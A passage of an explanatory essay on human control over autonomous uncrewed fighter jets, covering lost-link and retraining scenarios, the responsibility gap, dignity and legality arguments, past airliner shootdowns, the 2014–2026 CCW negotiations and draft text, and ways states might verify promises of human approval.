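**The link fails.** Suppose that the square stays free of civil traffic but an enemy jams the link after one minute. The requirement for timely human judgement is no longer met, because the pilot cannot intervene. The tracking condition also fails, because the jet cannot respond if the pilot's reasons change. For example, a ceasefire might begin in the third minute, or headquarters might discover that the "hostile" contact is a friendly jet with a broken transponder. The tracing condition can still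 be met if the pilot knew, when giving the authorisation, that the jet would continue without a link.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares this kind of control to archery. An expert archer senses the wind and shoots during a lull, but the longer the arrow is in the air, the more can change before it lands. A long-range missile may fly for half a minute. A jammed jet with four minutes left on its authorisation could launch one just before those minutes run out.

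**Engineers have retrained the classifier.** In the last variation, the square is empty and the link works, but the night before, engineers replaced the classifier with one retrained to recognise a new enemy fighter. The new version may be more accurate overall, which would improve tracking. But the pilot knows only the old version's mistakes, so tracing fails unless someone else understands the new version and accepts responsibility for its use in this mission. The engineers may understand it, but they did not choose the mission and may assume that the pilot can judge when to use it. The jet's behaviour is also less predictable to the pilot. The update can therefore make the jet more accurate while reducing human control over it. The air force could restore the pilot's understanding by testing the new version and briefing pilots on its mistakes before they fly with it.

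### The responsibility gap

The retrained classifier is a small example of a problem that Matthias (2004) described in *The responsibility gap*. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that neither can predict what a machine that learns will do, so neither can fairly be blamed for it. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

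Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. He considered its designers, the officer who ordered its use and the weapon itself. The designers meant the weapon to make its own choices, the officer could not foresee this one, and punishing the weapon seems pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that none of the three could justly be blamed. He also held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so using such weapons would be unethical.

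One reply to Sparrow's argument is that the weapon is only a sophisticated tool. An officer who releases a weapon whose behaviour he cannot predict is responsible for taking that risk, much as a drunk driver is responsible for driving. A fighter's software also need not keep learning in flight. Engineers can test a version that no longer changes and estimate how often it makes mistakes, and the officer can then decide whether that rate is acceptable. Sparrow's argument is strongest for machines far more independent than any current fighter.

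States can also be responsible when no individual is. Nayak and colleagues point out that, under international law, the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. A government could therefore owe compensation for a destroyed airliner without a court having to decide which programmer or pilot was at fault. This would help the victims' families, but it would not give individuals much reason to be careful.

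The Patriot shootdowns make the gap look less new. In 2003, a Patriot crew killed two British airmen. People had written the software's rules and the crew had chosen to fire, but American investigators found no negligence by the crew. When many people each make a small mistake, it can be hard to blame any of them much, with or without machine learning. Machine learning may also prevent investigators from finding the faulty rule.

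### Dignity

Some opponents think it would be wrong for a machine to decide to kill even if it never made a mistake. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to diplomats, the campaign group Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, object to giving machines life-and-death decisions that only people have made before. They argue that a person who kills can at least recognise the victim as another human being, which a machine cannot do.

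Sparrow defended a version of this argument in *Robots and respect*, but conceded that its strongest form assumes the robot itself does the killing. If the commander kills by means of the robot, whether the act is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Sparrow thought this was still enough to justify a ban. A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argued that there is no real moral difference in this respect between autonomous weapons and the weapons that armies already accept.

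A pilot who fires an AIM-120 from 30 kilometres away sees a symbol on a display, and the missile finds its target by radar. The enemy pilot dies without anyone having seen him. If that is acceptable in air combat, it is hard to explain why he suffers a much greater indignity when software chooses the moment to fire. The remaining difference is that the human pilot decided to shoot down that particular aircraft and might have decided not to.

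### Could machines obey the law better?

In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not get frightened or angry, or want to avenge a friend. It also does not have to protect its own life, so it can wait for better evidence before it shoots. This last point applies well to an uncrewed jet, which has no pilot on board to protect.

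Critics reply that a machine cannot make the judgements the law requires, especially about proportionality. Article 36 also objects in principle that the legal duties belong to the commander, while the machine carries out a process that the commander expects to have lawful results. This is right about the duties, but it does not answer Arkin's practical claim. If software killed fewer civilians than pilots did, an air force would have a strong moral reason to use it.

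Nobody has published the evidence needed to test that claim for fighters, such as how often an agent would attack the wrong aircraft. Arkin's argument supports using software to check the pilot as much as it supports replacing the pilot. For example, software could block a missile launch at anything it identifies as an airliner, even after a pilot has approved the shot. Requiring approval from both would prevent more mistaken shots than relying on either alone, unless both made the same mistake, but it would also block some valid shots.

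Copies of the same software also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas one pilot may correctly read a display that another misreads. If an air force puts a faulty classifier in 500 jets, all of them may make the same mistake on the same night.

### Is the phrase too vague?

In *Evaluating human control*, Article 36 calls "meaningful human control" a placeholder, and it has never claimed that "meaningful" settles how much control is enough. It argues that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as open to interpretation, and that choosing any of them leaves governments with the same work to do. This is a fair answer to supporters of the American standard, which relies on the undefined word "appropriate", but it would not help a pilot decide whether to authorise an attack for five minutes or ten.

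The term can also leave unclear what humans must control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that people often omit the words "over individual attacks". They might then mean control over the weapon, or over functions such as choosing a target. In the five-minute case, the pilot controls the jet while the link works, because she can call it back, but she does not choose its targets and may not know about an attack until the jet has fired. Two governments could therefore both promise meaningful human control but disagree about whether to allow this authorisation.

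Some military researchers have the opposite complaint, that the standard is too demanding. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think it assumes that people will micromanage simple machines. They prefer the model of an officer who states the purpose and limits of a mission and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. An earlier work, also called *Meaningful human command* (2023), proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" before they deploy an autonomous weapon. The five-minute authorisation is a simple order of this kind. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that as combat gets faster, commanders may come to see the person as a bottleneck, which would make such orders attractive.

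This model works with people because a good subordinate understands why an order was given and can recognise when it no longer makes sense. A wingman told to attack everything in an area would probably question the order if he saw an airliner there. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines meet several principles of this style of command only in some contexts. Until a jet can recognise when an order no longer makes sense, its commander has to foresee the exceptions, which is easier if the order lasts five minutes than if it lasts an hour.

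### Is air combat an easier case?

The British doctrine note that Article 36 criticised in 2013 said that some autonomy was "probably achievable now" against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings. The sky seems to fit that description, because it contains no houses or schools and most objects in it are large, metallic and visible on radar. Airliners usually transmit their identity and follow planned routes. Article 36 also accepts that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land, and the same could be true of the sky.

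But human crews have shot down airliners in these supposedly simple surroundings. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. He was close enough to see its lights, but his commanders took it for an American reconnaissance plane. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176. Iranian investigators blamed a misaligned radar and said the operator had fired without permission after failing to reach his commanders.

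These cases are evidence that human approval is not enough, but they only partly support Arkin. The Vincennes's system recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending, so software that used the recorded altitude would have had better information than they did. In 1983, software that treated every silent intruder as hostile would probably have made the same mistake as the Soviet commanders. In 2020, the operator broke a rule against firing without an order. A launcher that stayed locked until an order arrived would have enforced that rule without any AI.

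The number of airliners also makes a small error rate dangerous. If an armed jet near a busy route assessed 200 airliners a day and mistook one in 5,000 for an enemy, it would make a mistake every 25 days on average, and each mistake could kill a few hundred people. Governments can close the airspace when fighting starts, but Iran had not done so on the night of the 2020 shootdown.

When uncrewed jets fight each other, the targets are only machines, so most of the worry about dignity disappears, leaving the danger of hitting something else. A crewed fighter has one or two people aboard, and a radar plane may carry a dozen. These crews are combatants, so an enemy may lawfully attack them, but they are no less human than soldiers on the ground. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* finds the ethical concerns most acute for weapons that target people directly. A jet that searches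 for aircraft does not target people directly, but its missile may still kill the crew.

The law of war also protects medical aircraft and forbids attacks on crew members who parachute from an aircraft in distress. A transport plane carrying wounded soldiers may have the same shape and radar echo as one carrying ammunition, so the software would need other information to tell them apart.

An air force could let software attack without specific approval only when the target is a type of aircraft with no cockpit. This would answer much of the dignity objection, and a human would still decide whether to attack any crewed aircraft. But the rule would not work for converted jets such as the US Air Force's QF-16 target drones, which are old F-16s that can fly with nobody aboard and look much like piloted F-16s on radar.

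## The United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons

Campaigners proposed meaningful human control as the basis of a treaty, and governments have been discussing one in Geneva since 2014. On 21 November 2026, the governments agreed to spend two more years drawing up an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol.

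### What the November conference decided

Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed completing negotiations on a binding text within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

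Under the compromise, the parties are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said governments would decide at the end whether the text should be binding, non-binding or a mixture. The mandate does not use the word "negotiate", but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the work would require intensive negotiations (Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*).

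Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The experts' previous task was only to list elements that an instrument might contain, so the new task is progress, but governments could fulfil it with a non-binding declaration.

Diplomats said Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference's usual review of how well states follow the convention.

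### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's parties held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles. The principles affirm that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but set no limit on how long or how widely a weapon may search for targets. By 2023 the group had agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

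Later that year the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. He called it his "best guess" at those elements (Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). Officially, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th, after the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", an old diplomatic way of meeting a deadline.

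The UN General Assembly has pushed from outside. It decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons do not bind states. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and in which every member state has a seat, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023:

| Year | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
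| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution that, in the ICRC's words, called on governments "to negotiate an instrument". Support has been high but flat. The biggest change came from the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025.

In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. The Associated Press describes this as a deadline for starting negotiations (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)), but Nakamitsu said Guterres had wanted governments to finish them by the end of the year. Governments missed both targets.

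### What the draft contains

The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains the full draft, which the group amended before adopting its report. The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator set the target parameters beforehand. It also counts if it is used only to destroy objects, so the definition could include a jet that attacks only other uncrewed jets.

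Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair said that whether a system meets the final definition depends on what it "is capable of doing", not on its intended purpose, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. As in the US directive, a weapon is autonomous if people specify only a class of targets and the weapon picks among them, but not if people have identified a particular formation themselves.

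The December draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of complying with the law of war. It would also ban attacks on civilians and any use whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Most of what it would ban is already illegal. The last ban is the most useful for a fighter because it depends on the circumstances, so the same jet might comply over a closed test range but not near an airport.

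For weapons that pass these tests, the draft lists measures that states "should" take:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself
- keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- make sure someone can deactivate it in time "and/or" build in a way for it to destroy or deactivate itself

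Under the draft, states should also test the weapon, train its operators, guard against automation bias and review the legality of changes that significantly affect how it selects targets. The draft gives no figures, so an air force could set a time limit of either 20 minutes or 20 hours and claim to have followed the draft.

In September the chair deleted a paragraph under which states would not make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text as a basis for further work.

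### The disputed words

The draft avoids the word "meaningful". The December version calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States objected in 2025 that this phrase was new, was not a requirement of the law of war and meant different things to different governments (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). By the final session the wording had become "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" before both nouns, presumably because a state could otherwise argue that software may exercise the control.

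Delegates also disagreed about whether weapons must be "predictable" and "explainable". A strict rule on explanations could exclude many neural networks, including some that make fewer errors than the software they replace. One delegation suggested that a system need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, according to a United Nations transcript. That seems sensible, but someone would still have to decide how predictable and explainable a system must be to meet that standard.

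### Two tiers and the Red Cross proposal

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the rest. They disagree mainly about which weapons to ban. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict.

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations but proposes two additions, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

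The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. Some civilian objects become lawful targets only because of how an army uses them. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Tanks do not change status this way, so software that correctly identifies one is less likely to attack something the law protects.

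This proposal would place few restrictions on air-to-air combat. Software could still attack an enemy fighter, because the fighter is a military objective by nature and its target profile represents an aircraft, not the pilot inside. But software could not choose to attack a chartered airliner carrying troops, even if the law allowed a human commander to do so. An uncrewed jet also could not hunt for soldiers on the ground.

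### How the draft would apply to an uncrewed fighter

These invented configurations show how the December draft would probably work, read with the chair's explanation of the definition.

| What the jet does | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Fires only at an aircraft or formation that a person picked, and has no other mode | Outside the definition; the ordinary law of war applies |
| Picks enemy fighters of listed types in closed airspace for 20 minutes, with at most two attacks | Permitted with limits |
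| Does the same near an airline route, with a classifier nobody has tested on airliners | Forbidden, because its users cannot anticipate and limit the effects |
| Adds target types or widens its area by itself in flight | Contrary to the recommended safeguards |
| Keeps attacking without a link until a timer runs out | Unclear |
| Shoots back at anything that attacks it | Unclear |

The words "and/or" cause much of the uncertainty about lost link. A jet that stops attacking when its timer runs out arguably has a self-deactivation mechanism, so it might satisfy that clause even if nobody can communicate with it. Whether its users can still anticipate the effects depends on how much could change before the timer runs out.

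The December draft does not exempt self-defence but leaves room to exclude "certain types of systems" later, so how it would treat self-defence is unclear. Türkiye already reads the clause on mission parameters as allowing self-protection. Without an exemption, Patriot's automatic mode would probably also count as an autonomous weapon, though the draft would regulate it rather than ban it.

Defining weapons by capability prevents an air force from escaping the rules by promising never to switch on a mode that its jet already has. But engineers may be able to install new mission software in hours, and the chair's explanation does not settle whether "capable" includes anything a quick update could add. If it does, almost every armed uncrewed jet is an autonomous weapon, but if only the software now installed counts, a jet could enter and leave the definition overnight.

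### Why governments disagree

Russia maintains that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for extra restrictions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate argued in September that these weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own form of human control. He also called talks in other forums counterproductive. Russia can block a decision in the CCW, so it has an interest in keeping the talks there.

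The United States wants the experts to spell out existing law and practical ways of following it. Its complaint about vague terms is fair, although the Pentagon's own standard of "appropriate" judgment is also vague. India voted against the Assembly's first resolution in 2023. It considers a treaty premature and the CCW the proper forum.

China supports developing rules within the convention by consensus. In September it joined the consensus on a working definition far broader than its own 2018 definition, which covered only weapons that nobody could stop. But the group agreed the new definition without prejudice to later talks, so China can still return to its old one.

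Britain welcomed the report and wants a way forward that can "command broad support" and draws on military and technical expertise. Its September statements did not call for binding rules. Britain seems to value keeping the military powers in the talks more than setting a deadline.

Austria argues that a treaty is needed because "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" would undermine the law. This is the best answer to the Russian position. Existing law forbids attacks on airliners but does not specify how long a jet may search for targets without supervision, so two air forces could adopt very different limits and both claim to comply. Austria also warned that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not resolve the remaining disputes. According to LB.ua, Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, even though both sides in its current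 war rely heavily on drones.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict all others. In *Box IV* (2026), its March statement to the experts, the coalition asked for the recommended safeguards to become legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch fear unlawful killings, biased algorithms and the loss of accountability. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an official of the organisation accuses some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

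### Consensus or a treaty elsewhere

Under that rule, any of the 128 parties can stop a decision. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. A 2003 protocol does deal with unexploded munitions, but mostly with clearing them up after a war.

Governments have bypassed the CCW's consensus rule before. When CCW talks failed to produce a ban on landmines in 1996, a group of states negotiated one outside the CCW and signed it in 1997. A similar process produced the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. The General Assembly can also convene negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

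The United States, Russia, China and India joined none of these treaties. An autonomous-weapons treaty without the United States, China and Türkiye would leave out some of the countries furthest along in developing uncrewed fighters. It could still bind their allies and the countries that buy their weapons, and embarrass countries that stayed out. But embarrassment does little to restrain a government that feels threatened. In 2025, for example, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, began leaving the landmine treaty.

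The CCW's consensus rule keeps the military powers in the talks but lets them weaken the text. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. If the new mandate produces only a declaration in 2028, those states will have a much better case for moving the negotiations to another forum, with most of a text already drafted.

### Checking a promise about software

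Rival states cannot see whether each other's jets wait for human approval, and the December draft has no international verification system. It encourages states to voluntarily share their practices on legal reviews, subject to security and commercial secrecy, and leaves them to investigate their own incidents.

Reading the source code would be of limited use even if a government allowed it. Inspectors could find an instruction that requires human approval before launch, but they would still have to test any neural network, and the owner would not want a rival to discover the network's mistakes.

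Inspectors could more easily check that the software had not changed. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. Inspectors could watch tests of one version, record its hash and later compare it with the hash of the software on an operational jet, without reading either file. This would work only if they could trust the jet's computer to report the hash correctly. If the software were updated often, they would also have to watch new tests often.

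A separate approval device would be simpler to inspect. If a small electronic unit blocked every launch without a valid human approval, inspectors could examine the unit and its wiring without examining the secret mission software. The owner could still install a bypass after the inspectors left. The device would confirm only that someone had approved the launch, not that the person had good information or time to think.

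Records could help inspectors check after a war whether humans had approved the attacks. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who support a ban, proposed in 2013 that states keep tamper-resistant records of each attack. For a fighter, these might include who approved the shot, what the operator saw and which software was running. Suppose an air force fired 400 missiles and 20 of the shots lacked human approval. Inspectors who examined 30 records at random would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one unapproved shot, and examining 55 would raise that to about 95%. They could also compare the number of records with the number of missiles missing from the stockpile, which would make it harder to hide a shot.

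These checks would not reassure a pilot in wartime, when a rival could switch off its approval rule and keep the records secret. Many arms treaties work without such reassurance. The landmine treaty, for example, relies mainly on annual reports from its members, not routine inspections. But unlike mines, which leave evidence in the ground, a change to a jet's software may leave none. Allies that want to share airspace could try the checks first.
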